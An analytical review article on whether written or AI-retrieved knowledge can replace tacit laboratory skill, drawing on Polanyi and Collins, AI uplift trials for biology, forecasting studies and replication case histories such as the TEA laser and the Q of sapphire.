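# Does retrieved written knowledge substitute for tacit skill? Evidence on AI uplift and weapons risk

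## Codified knowledge, tacit knowledge and uplift

Codified knowledge, or explicit knowledge, is knowledge recorded in words, numbers or diagrams, so that others can copy and share it without its author. Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has fully put into words, and perhaps nobody could. For example, a bread recipe is codified, but knowing by feel when the dough has been kneaded enough is tacit, and bakers learn it by making a lot of bread or working alongside someone who has.

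AI systems can now find, read and explain documents in minutes, which makes codified knowledge much easier to use. According to a long-standing argument, published information is not enough to build biological or nuclear weapons, because the builders also need skills that they cannot learn by reading. If AI can substitute for those skills, the argument is weaker. Some specialists never accepted it. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) say they think their field relies on it too heavily.

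### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in the 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell." Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from cycling and swimming. A cyclist can keep their balance without being able to explain how, or even while believing a wrong explanation. Polanyi attributed this to how attention works. The cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and merely relies on the muscular acts that make it up, much as a batsman watches the ball and relies on the bat. Switching attention to the parts disrupts the action, so the things skilled people rely on are the things they are least able to describe.

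Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they can't fully put into words. In his view, teaching works only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to follow the instructions, and in doing so discovers something the teacher couldn't say. Researchers can aid training by breaking a movement into its component acts, but the learner still has to find the knack of combining them.

Tacit knowledge includes judgement as well as dexterity. A medical student can learn every symptom in the textbook and still be unable to diagnose a patient without bedside practice. One of Polanyi's examples is Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic bomb documents to the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice called Gold, and recognised him only when he saw a film of him walking about.

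Polanyi went further and held that all understanding, including reading, has a tacit part. A written instruction has no effect until a reader grasps what it refers to in their situation. If that is right, a document is never enough on its own, and explaining a passage to someone who cannot yet apply it is a real contribution. But Polanyi also allowed that the boundary between tacit and codified knowledge can move, because people who attend to the details of a skill can put some of them into words.

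The concept of tacit knowledge also had a political use. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, traces it to Polanyi's fear of state-planned science. If scientific knowledge was too personal for a government to possess, that was a good argument for leaving scientists alone. This history doesn't justify rejecting the concept, but it is a reason to ask whether each piece of know-how really can't be put into words.

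The standard definitions leave that question open. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, quotes definitions from a 1995 article by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can store it and pass it on by impersonal means. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This definition covers both tips that nobody has bothered to record, which a search engine can find once somebody writes them down, and know-how that cannot be put into words, which even better search will not retrieve.

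### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist whose first paper on the subject followed scientists learning to build a new kind of laser, distinguished these cases. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge could be written down but usually is not. Sometimes its owners keep it secret, and sometimes an expert does not realise what a newcomer needs to know, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". For example, a baker who has used the same oven for twenty years may forget to mention in a recipe that the oven runs hot.

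Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that people acquire through practice. Collins gives the example of balancing on a bicycle.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group rather than to any one member. The same cyclist draws on it in traffic, where the rider must stay upright and also know how people on that road behave and what they expect.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a response to reviewers of the book, Collins argues that relational and somatic knowledge could both be made explicit in principle, and that only collective knowledge could not, as far as anyone can now foresee. Scientists might one day write a complete account of how a rider balances, but a beginner who read it would not necessarily be able to stay on the bicycle. Somatic knowledge that is explicable in principle may therefore still be hard to acquire from a text.

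Collins also stresses that the three kinds usually occur together. Machines can do much of a master baker's work, but they cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable, because that depends on what people count as good bread. All three kinds feel alike to a learner, who has to get even the relational part from a person until somebody writes it down. This makes evidence about tacit knowledge hard to interpret. If a laboratory fails with a published method and succeeds after the method's inventor visits, the inventor may have spent a week training someone in a manual skill or may have supplied one sentence missing from the instructions.

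Writers on weapons often say "weak" for relational tacit knowledge and "communal" for collective tacit knowledge, though the second pair of terms doesn't match exactly. Jia and colleagues use "communal" for the coordinated expertise of people who work together, and they allow that it may in principle reduce to weak or somatic knowledge. Collective knowledge, for Collins, is held by a whole society, like the rules of a language. The relevant group in a weapons programme is usually a team or an organisation, so whether its know-how could be written down is partly a factual question about that group.

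### What a document-augmented agent does

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns from an enormous body of text by adjusting a very large set of numbers. After training, it keeps these numbers but no copy of the text to consult. When it answers from the numbers alone, it is recalling. Recall tends to be good on subjects that many authors have covered and unreliable on a detail that appeared in one obscure place, but the prose is equally fluent in both cases.

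A document-augmented agent is an AI system that searches for documents, reads them and uses them to answer or act over several steps. For example, someone might ask one why their bread keeps collapsing.

1. *Search.* The agent turns the complaint into one or more queries and sends them to a search engine or to a private collection of documents.
2. *Select.* It gets back titles and short extracts, and picks the ones that look relevant.
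3. *Read.* The software copies the chosen pages into the model's context, which is the text the model can draw on while it writes.
4. *Answer.* The model composes a reply from those pages, ideally naming them. If something is missing, it goes back and searches again with a better query.
5. *Act.* Some agents can also run a calculation, fill in an order form or operate an instrument. The outcome enters the context and shapes the next step.

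When a person does the physical work, feedback comes from that person, who reports that the loaf has collapsed again and perhaps sends a photograph.

Retrieval gives the model access to documents that are newer than its training data or too rare for it to have learned much from, and it lets the user check the source. A model working from recall may invent a plausible detail, while one that retrieves may choose a bad page, misread a good one, or leave out whatever its author did. In practice, retrieval also relies on recall, because the model needs some recalled knowledge to know what to search for and to judge what it finds.

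Such a system is best suited to finding relational knowledge. The hot oven missing from the recipe may be mentioned in a complaint on a baking forum, and an agent that reads forty pages has a fair chance of finding it. The system can also describe somatic skills and perhaps offer corrections after each attempt, but a person still has to learn them through physical practice.

Experiments rarely isolate retrieval. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices, people with little or no laboratory experience, on biology problems they could solve at a computer (*in silico*). The AI group could use several ordinary chat models and, once an hour, the research agent Gemini Deep Research. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) worked in a wet lab, where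 people handle physical biological material. They gave one group ChatGPT o1 and encouraged its members to use the "deep research" mode. Both studies measure the overall effect of access to AI, without separating search from recall.

### Uplift and its arithmetic

Uplift is how much better people do with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. Most trials of this kind, including Zhang and colleagues', take those resources to be the internet. The industry threshold in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) is also comparative. It concerns AI that significantly enables non-experts to create biological threats "as compared to other baseline resources".

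*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents several incompatible meanings of "uplift", including one at OpenAI that referred to improvement between model versions rather than to human performance. The word also implies a gain, although an experiment can find no effect or a harmful one. The guidelines propose a template that requires anyone using the term to specify the people and task, the kind of AI access, the outcome and how much it changed, the comparison, and the time period.

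The choice of comparison group deserves the most attention. In the trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the internet group could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube and could read forums but not post, while the organisers blocked chatbots and messaging. The AI group had the same resources plus chatbots. The gap between the groups therefore measures what AI adds for someone who already has plenty of text and video but no human adviser. It is also getting harder to keep a control group free of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built in and that control group members can use chatbots after hours.

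There are two common ways to express the result. Take invented numbers: 10 of 100 people succeed at a task with the internet alone, and 15 of 100 succeed with AI as well. The risk ratio is the success rate in one group divided by the rate in the other, here

0.15 ÷ 0.10 = 1.5.

A rise from 10% to 15% is a difference of 5 percentage points and a risk ratio of 1.5. Both figures are correct, but they can leave very different impressions. A rise from 40% to 60% has the same ratio but a difference of 20 points, and a rise from 0.10% to 0.15% has the same ratio but a difference of only 0.05 points. Estimating how many extra people would succeed requires the difference and the number who try.

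Chance also affects the result. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio of 1.5 (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 0.7 to about 3.2. The invented result is therefore compatible with AI tripling the success rate or lowering it somewhat. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to roughly 1.2 to 1.9.

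Most real tasks have several steps, and success requires completing all of them, so small gains at each step can compound. If a task has four independent steps and AI raises the chance of passing each from 50% to 60%, the chance of finishing rises from about 6% to about 13%. The risk ratio is 1.2 for each step but 2.1 for the whole task. If there is also a fifth step that AI does not help with and that only 2% of people pass, the ratio stays at 2.1, but the difference shrinks from almost 7 percentage points to little more than a tenth of a point. A test that covers only the steps AI helps with would not show this drop.

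Uplift is also different from ability. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that if most of the control group can finish a task, the experiment cannot detect uplift even where it exists. The control group's success is then the finding of interest, because those participants had only codified knowledge and video, which falls somewhere between a text and a demonstration. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) asks developers to publish scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together, which would help distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from a user who cannot elicit or apply it.

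### Replace, teach, bypass

"Substitute" has at least three meanings in this debate, and people who disagree are sometimes using different ones.

In the strongest sense of substitution, text replaces the skill, so that someone who has never baked can follow the instructions and produce a decent loaf at the first attempt. The best evidence on this comes from people who work from documents with no expert to ask, such as laboratories trying to repeat a published experiment or weapons programmes that had the plans but not the experts. Written tests on a computer are only partial evidence. They can show that the right information is available, which is much of what a person needs when the missing knowledge is relational, but much less of it when the knowledge is somatic.

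Text can also help people learn the skill faster. The beginner still has to ruin some loaves, but ruins ten instead of thirty. Similarly, Romero-Severson and colleagues separate "real uplift", a gain in practical ability at the bench, from uplift in knowledge, and suggest that AI might help to pass on tacit knowledge that normally takes years of practice. Testing this requires trials that last long enough for people to improve and that record how many attempts they needed, so Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts over eight weeks.

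Technology can also bypass the skill, as a bread machine does. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built the method into a machine, and users now need only learn to operate it. Deskilling is the general claim that new technology reduces the expertise a task requires. Evidence for it comes from the history of techniques and from laboratories that hand work over to automated equipment. A bench trial in which novices do everything by hand provides almost no evidence for or against this claim.

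## Theory: what can written instructions carry?

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Protocols for most ordinary biology techniques have been public for decades, but theorists disagree about how much they help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Some think that the most important know-how is never written down. Others think that people can write most of it down, or that beginners pick up the rest faster than the sceptics suppose.

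### What a protocol leaves out

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University who has interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists, is one of the leading sceptics. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026), she argues that a protocol is an incomplete record of its author's knowledge, because it contains only what the author could express in words or formulas. It also describes work in one particular place, and each new laboratory has to adapt it to different equipment, water, supplies and staff experience. Finally, a user without skill cannot check the instructions, and so cannot spot the serious errors that AI systems sometimes make in protocols and troubleshooting advice. Her main evidence is the Soviet programme, in which factories with extensive protocols could not produce two weapons until the designers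 came to help.

The point about adaptation applies less to an AI agent than to a printed document. An agent can take local conditions into account if the user reports them, and it can search for advice on the specific equipment. But it depends on what the user notices. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses conditions that laboratories don't measure, and describes scientists who fail repeatedly, then succeed, and believe they did the same thing every time. An agent can't retrieve a cause that nobody recorded. However, if the experts don't know why the last attempt worked, some of their success may come from persistence, and a beginner can be persistent too.

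The point about checking depends on how much a beginner can learn from failure, since someone who cannot judge a piece of advice can still try it and see what happens. In the essay *Tacit Knowledge*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI argues that novices working alone would see their cultures fail and might not understand why for weeks, if ever. People can learn from failures whose cause is unclear, but slowly, so part of the disagreement is about how much time and how many attempts a beginner has.

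In an essay based on daily practice, Olvera argues that biology works by apprenticeship, more like plumbing or surgery than like other sciences. A protocol may call for handling a liquid "gently", but how gently depends on the material and the tool, and experienced workers adjust their thumb pressure accordingly. They also notice when a sample looks or smells slightly wrong. Students sometimes need more than fifty attempts before a basic technique works.

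An AI system would handle some of these examples better than others because they involve different kinds of knowledge. Knowing that an incubator runs hot in warm weather is relational knowledge, and a note taped to the door would convey it. Knowing how hard to press with the thumb is somatic. Recognising that something looks wrong is partly perception and partly judgement, and a system that can examine photographs might help with it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts this. When asked on the Hear This Idea podcast about a machine that tells users whether their cells look healthy, she replied that she didn't think technology could capture that kind of skill, and that a human would always have to be somewhere in the chain.

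A commenter who had worked with DNA called Olvera's essay "a slight exaggeration". The commenter thought that a few delicate materials do require perfect technique, but that ordinary hand-eye coordination is enough for most of the rest, and that introductory chemistry courses already teach students to recognise a misleading instrument reading. An anonymous comment is weak evidence about biology, but this one points to a gap in the argument. Olvera describes a collection of difficult operations but gives no count of how often a typical project runs into one.

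### Where know-how resides

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that some analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly when they treat it as a stock of laboratory tips that better tools will eventually help write down. She accepts that scientists who work side by side can make some of their know-how explicit, but she thinks tacit knowledge is held in several "reservoirs", each with something the others lack.

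Individuals hold personal knowledge, which they build up over years of practice. They may be unaware of part of it, and may pass it on to a colleague without either of them realising. According to the Hear This Idea interview, passing it on usually takes several months to a year of working together. Teams hold communal knowledge, which no member fully possesses and which tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations hold a third kind in their habits of reasoning and in the way they divide up work, which affects whether people pass on what they learn to the colleagues who need it. A covert programme is at a particular disadvantage, because secrecy requires separating people who need to talk to each other to learn.

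Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that repeating or adapting past work requires all of these, and that no single person can have them all. If so, an AI system that coaches one person at a bench addresses only part of the problem. But her term "communal knowledge" seems to cover two things. A team knows more than any one member partly because its members have different specialities, and a language model trained on a wide range of text from all of those specialities could plausibly fill some of the gaps. A team also knows how to work together, which its members learn by doing and which text is much less likely to supply.

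Her claim that all the reservoirs are necessary is also based on large state programmes, which had to move work between institutes and produce on an industrial scale, so it may not hold for smaller efforts. A trial in which individuals attempt a few bench tasks cannot refute the claim, because such a trial leaves out most of what she thinks is difficult. She asks analysts to begin with the user, because a complete beginner, a working biologist and a former weapons scientist would get different things from the same document.

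### Putting know-how into words

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), published by the research organisation RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that safety assessors should stop treating a lack of tacit knowledge as a safeguard. In their view, technical projects succeed because of identifiable "elements of success", which both people and language models can describe in words. People with no formal training have also completed difficult technical tasks. Brent and McKelvey conclude that assessors should test directly whether models can guide users through each element. They are blunter in the abstract of an earlier version (June 2025), where they write that assessors "mistakenly assume" that developing a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge.

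Much of Brent and McKelvey's argument depends on how they define tacit knowledge. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post that examines their paper, they count knowledge as tacit only while people cannot easily articulate it, so it stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words. They then propose to break tacit knowledge down into separate capabilities and have AI models articulate guidance on each.

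If a baker writes out forty tips, none of the forty is tacit any more on this definition. The list may still omit things the baker didn't think of, and the baker won't notice them by rereading it. Someone else has to bake from the list to find out. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's usage has the opposite weakness. She mostly uses "tacit knowledge" for what nobody can articulate, so documents omit it by definition, but this doesn't show how much the omission matters.

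Brent and McKelvey's argument also requires that a reader can do the task described, but an accurate description does not show that the reader can. It shows only that the information exists and, if a model wrote it, that the model has the information. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* leaves open whether AI lowers the barrier "or just makes the explicit parts of the workflow look deceptively easy".

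An anecdote from the Hear This Idea interview shows that a technique can take long practice even when it is easy to describe. During the Cold War, Western physicists disbelieved Soviet measurements of the quality of sapphire because their own results were so much worse. A scientist from the former Soviet Union later visited a British laboratory and showed his colleagues the trick. He greased the thread that suspended the sapphire with oil from his own skin, while they used animal fat. This relational knowledge fits in one sentence, but the British group still needed about a year of practice to match his results. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also takes the story to show that people persevere when they have seen that something can be done. A document can tell readers that a result is achievable, but this helps them persevere only if they believe it.

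The argument that written instructions can carry tacit skill is stronger when the missing skill is judgement. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a pandemic-preparedness non-profit, offered an explanation in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* for why a model had beaten expert virologists at written troubleshooting questions. He said people may call this knowledge "tacit" because they can't keep so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them, whereas a language model can. If Götting is right, some of what looks like intuition is a large quantity of codified knowledge, and an AI system can have it without anyone putting anything new into words. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours that the same results refute the claim that the tacit barrier could never be overcome, but he conceded that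 a written test can't easily examine physical handling.

AI can also put into words what experts cannot. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, used real tutoring conversations in which a child makes a mistake in mathematics. Each came with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. The researchers showed examples to the language model GPT-4o and asked it to infer the steps the experts were following. They then asked people who had never tutored mathematics to reply to children's mistakes. Some received the model's steps, some received steps that expert tutors had described in interviews for an earlier study, and some received no guidance. After exclusions, there were 456 participants across five conditions. Novices who had the model's steps came closer to the experts' scores than those who had the experts'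 own account.

The result suggests that someone who observes enough skilled behaviour may be able to write down its rules, and the observer can be a machine. This undermines a common assumption in the debate, that know-how stays unwritten until its owner manages to express it. It is less clear how far the result extends to laboratory work. Tutoring by text is a verbal skill, so a transcript captures all of it, and the novices only had to write a few sentences. A record of skilled bench work would have to include movement and touch, and the learner would have to reproduce them physically. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey such skills better than text.

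### What a single success proves

Brent and McKelvey rely on examples of people who succeeded to argue that a written description can enable someone to do a task. Their main example is a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who made explosives for an attack in 2011 after learning mostly from the internet.

This case shows that an untrained person can complete dangerous technical work without an apprenticeship. It doesn't show how often such people succeed, because nobody knows how many tried. The success rate would be 20% if five people made serious attempts, but 0.02% if five thousand did. People who give up seldom leave a record, so the known cases are mostly the successful or spectacular ones. A low rate would matter a great deal for estimating the effect of AI, although the danger would not be negligible, since a single success could kill many people.

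The case also predates chatbots, so it is evidence of what a determined person could do with the internet alone. If it were typical, the control groups in uplift trials should do well and AI should add less. To argue that AI increases the danger, Brent and McKelvey must also claim that models enable more people to do what he did, and a success without a model can't establish that.

His work is not a clean example of text replacing skill, either. As *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* summarises the account, he had to go beyond written instructions, choose between alternatives and deal repeatedly with unexpected problems. Text helped him learn, but he also needed practice and persistence. Brent and McKelvey maintain that his work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. Even if they are right, a more complex task does not necessarily depend more on touch or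 judgement. For example, completing a tax return is more complex than baking a loaf of bread, but someone working from written guidance will probably do better with the tax return.

The failures that sceptics cite need the same scrutiny. Olvera's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult that employed specialists and failed to harm anyone with anthrax. The commenter who objected to the essay thought that the cult was unusually incompetent and that another group might not fail. A programme can also fail because of poor management, bad luck or fear of discovery, so a failure alone does not show that missing tacit knowledge was the cause. There are too few cases to average out these other factors. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that history records fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, which makes it very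 hard to say whether knowledge is the obstacle.

### Hard to describe, quick to learn

Whether people can put a skill into words is a separate question from how long it takes to learn. Some skills are hard to describe but can be learned in an afternoon. Few people could write instructions for tying a shoelace that worked for someone who had never seen it done, yet small children master it. The vocabulary of a foreign language takes years to learn, even though dictionaries contain all of it. People arguing about tacit knowledge often settle whether a skill can be put into words and assume they have also settled how long it takes to learn.

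Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, base their argument on this difference. They place laboratory know-how on a spectrum from routine execution to expert judgement. Routine execution means following documented instructions, and people make fewer mistakes as they repeat it. Expert judgement means diagnosing problems that no document covers, which takes years to learn and usually requires a mentor. They argue that calling all of this "tacit knowledge" conflates the two and makes them look like a single barrier, higher than the real one. They agree with the sceptics that expert judgement is a real obstacle for novices but, unlike the sceptics, think beginners can become competent at routine execution within weeks.

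Their evidence is the number of people who have done it. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. These figures show that many people can acquire basic competence. They are weaker evidence about learning from documents, because nearly all of these students had teachers, and the dispute is about whether text can replace a teacher. Amateurs who work at home are more relevant, but the ones who attract attention are those who succeeded.

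The argument also assumes that the simplest route to serious harm requires only foundational skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reject this premise. She argues that assessors concentrate on the first stage of a long process, and that every later stage requires different expertise. Someone could accept everything Jia and colleagues say about how quickly people learn routine work and still agree with her on this. The many examples of delicate technique in Olvera's essay rebut Jia and colleagues only if those techniques are both necessary and slow to learn.

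### What each side predicts

None of these writers gives a number for how novices would do in a trial, but their positions imply different results.

If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Olvera are right, novices should do poorly in the laboratory with or without AI. High AI scores on written tests should not translate into practical success, and the gap between the two should grow as tasks get longer. People with laboratory training should gain more from AI than beginners, because they can recognise bad advice.

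If Brent and McKelvey are right, motivated novices with AI should finish noticeably more often than novices with only the internet, provided the model guides them through every element and not just the textbook parts. If Jia and colleagues are right that routine skills take only weeks to learn, many novices should succeed at routine tasks even without AI. A trial in which both groups did well would therefore support Jia and colleagues' view that inexperience is poor protection, even if it found no uplift.

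Before the results of Hong and colleagues' trial were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people what percentage of novices in each group would complete all three core laboratory tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

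| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists were the most optimistic about novices and expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI, with an implied risk ratio of about 1.3. This combination is roughly what Jia and colleagues' position implies. The superforecasters expected most people to fail and AI to roughly double the number who succeeded, an implied risk ratio of about 2.

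Both were too high. The trial found success rates of 6.6% with the internet alone and 5.2% with the internet and AI, a difference that chance could easily explain. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, but there were only 17 virologists, so the differences between groups of forecasters are uncertain. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had found a similar pattern when she interviewed former weapons scientists. They told her at first that a terrorist group could easily do their old work. When she asked them to go through it stage by stage, they kept mentioning things the group would have to know, and they became less sure. Experts may overestimate beginners because they no longer notice how much they themselves know.

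After learning the results, the respondents lowered their expectations. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if researchers repeated the trial with newer models in 2026, and 11% if they did so in 2030. Those forecasts are cautious, and Parry and colleagues point out that AI's scores on written benchmarks have risen faster than most forecasters expected. In a hypothetical repeat where 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the respondents' median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

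## Laboratory replication: working from the published paper

Scientists often try to repeat an experiment that another laboratory has published. When they have only the paper to go on, the attempt tests whether text can replace skill. These scientists already have training and a laboratory, so if they fail, a novice with the same paper would very likely fail too. If they succeed, that would be only weak evidence that a novice could.

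### Learning to build a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half that pressure. The device was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how other scientists learned to make one. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed members of each. He later interviewed members of the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

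Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with internal reports and preprints, though several had tried. Apart from the inventors, every laboratory that succeeded had personal contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. The person they learned from also had to have built one. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made the laser.

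The papers left out details such as the length of a wire. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor, a heavy component, on the bench. The wire from there to the top of the laser was then too long, and the laser didn't work. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect, but not how far apart they should be. One sentence could have conveyed this relational knowledge, but hardly anyone yet knew that the distance mattered.

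Written information could also make the work seem to require more precision than it did. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to machine them very precisely. One group found this impossibly difficult. But another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that a conversation between laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

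It would be easy to conclude that this kind of skill cannot travel on paper, but Collins's evidence is weaker than that. The early articles were mainly claims to have got there first, and some scientists told him that they would have misled a builder. A member of the inventing laboratory said that what people publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it." The British universities were also competing with each other, and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. (In the 2021 interview Collins remembered "very good information in the journals", which is hard to square with what people had told him at the time.)

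So the study mostly tested poor documents. Collins mentions one unusually thorough article, published shortly before he wrote, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, and had begun by telephoning the authors to check its measurements. Collins did not yet know whether the laboratory would succeed.

Personal contact did not guarantee success either. Attempts that followed a visit often failed, and one British group gave up after building what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser. The experts did not fully understand their own devices, and one developer had four conflicting theories of how they worked. The inventors had nobody to visit and succeeded by trial and error, while other people assured them that the idea could not work. Contact seems to have saved later builders a great deal of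 guesswork, but a laboratory with enough time and persistence might have managed without it, a possibility Collins did not rule out. He also thought that the laser probably suited his argument unusually well, because the field was so new that few scientists had picked up the relevant skills in training.

### Measuring sapphire

Collins's later case shows what a visit can add when the method is already in print. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals vibrate for an extraordinarily long time once set ringing. Physicists measure this by the quality factor, or Q, which is higher the longer the crystal rings. The group reported values of up to 400 million. Groups in the United States, Australia and Scotland tried to match this, but until 1999 none got above about 50 million.

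Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed the attempt at Glasgow University. In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow scientist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending it, but never got a reading above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and told them that this piece was not as good as he had said.

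The Glasgow scientists carried on where a sceptic might have stopped, because they had watched Checkhov work and trusted him. When he said that a change would make the reading worse, it did. They also had a physical reason to believe the Moscow results, since a crystal can easily lose energy by accident but is very unlikely to gain any, so mistakes tend to make Q too low. In the summer of 1999 Checkhov came back with another piece of sapphire, and after another week of long days the group measured a Q of over 100 million. One member later repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russian colleague present.

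Collins argues that trust in a result makes replication possible, because a group that doubts the original will give up too soon. This adds to the usual view that successful replication creates trust.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's version of this story centers on a single trick, greasing the thread that held the crystal with oil from the scientist's skin. Collins's account is more complicated. The Moscow group had already recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, in a book published in English in 1985, and Checkhov used lard and skin grease interchangeably. The difficulty was getting the amount right, since too much or too little grease spoiled the reading. A Glasgow scientist judged the amount by the band that the thread left on the crystal.

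The group also learned to hang the crystal on a much shorter thread, use silk instead of piano wire, and spend half as long pumping air out of the chamber on trial runs. Each of these changes could be described in one sentence. A diagram in the book even showed the short thread, though a reader could easily have taken the drawing as schematic. The scientists most valued what they called patience. They had been inclined to accept a reading if a morning's runs agreed, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

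It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to missing know-how. Collins blames it for at least some of the twenty years, but part of the final year was spent on a disappointing crystal. He mentions that an Australian group reported its own replication in July 1999, using a different kind of thread. He does not describe how that group learned to do it, so the case cannot show that visits were essential.

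### The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology

Collins chose difficult techniques, and two cases cannot show how often published papers fall short. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, gives a better idea. Its researchers selected 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. For each experiment, they tried to write a complete protocol from the paper and its supplementary material, then asked the original authors for anything missing. Outside experts reviewed the plans before laboratory work began.

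Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, rated how much clarification the team needed for each experiment.

| Clarification needed | Experiments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Few | 17 | 9% |
| Some | 77 | 40% |
| Moderate | 60 | 31% |
| Strong | 29 | 15% |
| Extreme | 10 | 5% |

None of the 193 descriptions was complete. Most of the gaps that Errington and colleagues describe were mundane, such as missing catalogue numbers, quantities, or exact measurement days. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments. For 32%, they were no help at all or did not reply.

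A full protocol was often not enough to complete an experiment. Delays, costs and missing materials reduced the 193 experiments to 87 with approved plans, and the laboratories started 76 of them. They had to change the procedure in 51 of these, but could make all the necessary changes in only 21. In one case the team could not prepare the cells that the experiment required, even with fresh materials and suggestions from the original authors, so it stopped before testing the original claim. The project completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. Each paper took almost four years on average, including peer review.

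Experiments that were completed often failed to reproduce the original result. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) compared repeated results with the originals. Of the 112 effects they could judge by five yes-or-no criteria for successful replication, 51 (46%) passed at least three. Where the original paper had reported a positive effect, the median effect in the repeat was 85% smaller.

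### What a failed replication proves

When a competent laboratory follows the instructions and the experiment does not work, researchers often infer that the instructions left out tacit knowledge. Bissell (2013) made a version of this argument about biology in *The risks of the replication drive*. She wrote that some techniques are so hard to master that people in her own laboratory often need months, or even a year, to repeat an experiment. An outside group that fails after a few weeks may not have learned the technique.

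That is plausible, but it can explain away any failure. The original result might have been a fluke or an exaggeration. For example, the cancer project repeated 15 animal experiments. The original papers reported assigning animals to groups at random for only one of them, and reported blinding, keeping the people who run an experiment from knowing which animals had which treatment, for none. Journals are also more likely to publish striking results, and small experiments produce some by chance, so repeats would tend to find smaller effects even if everyone's technique were perfect.

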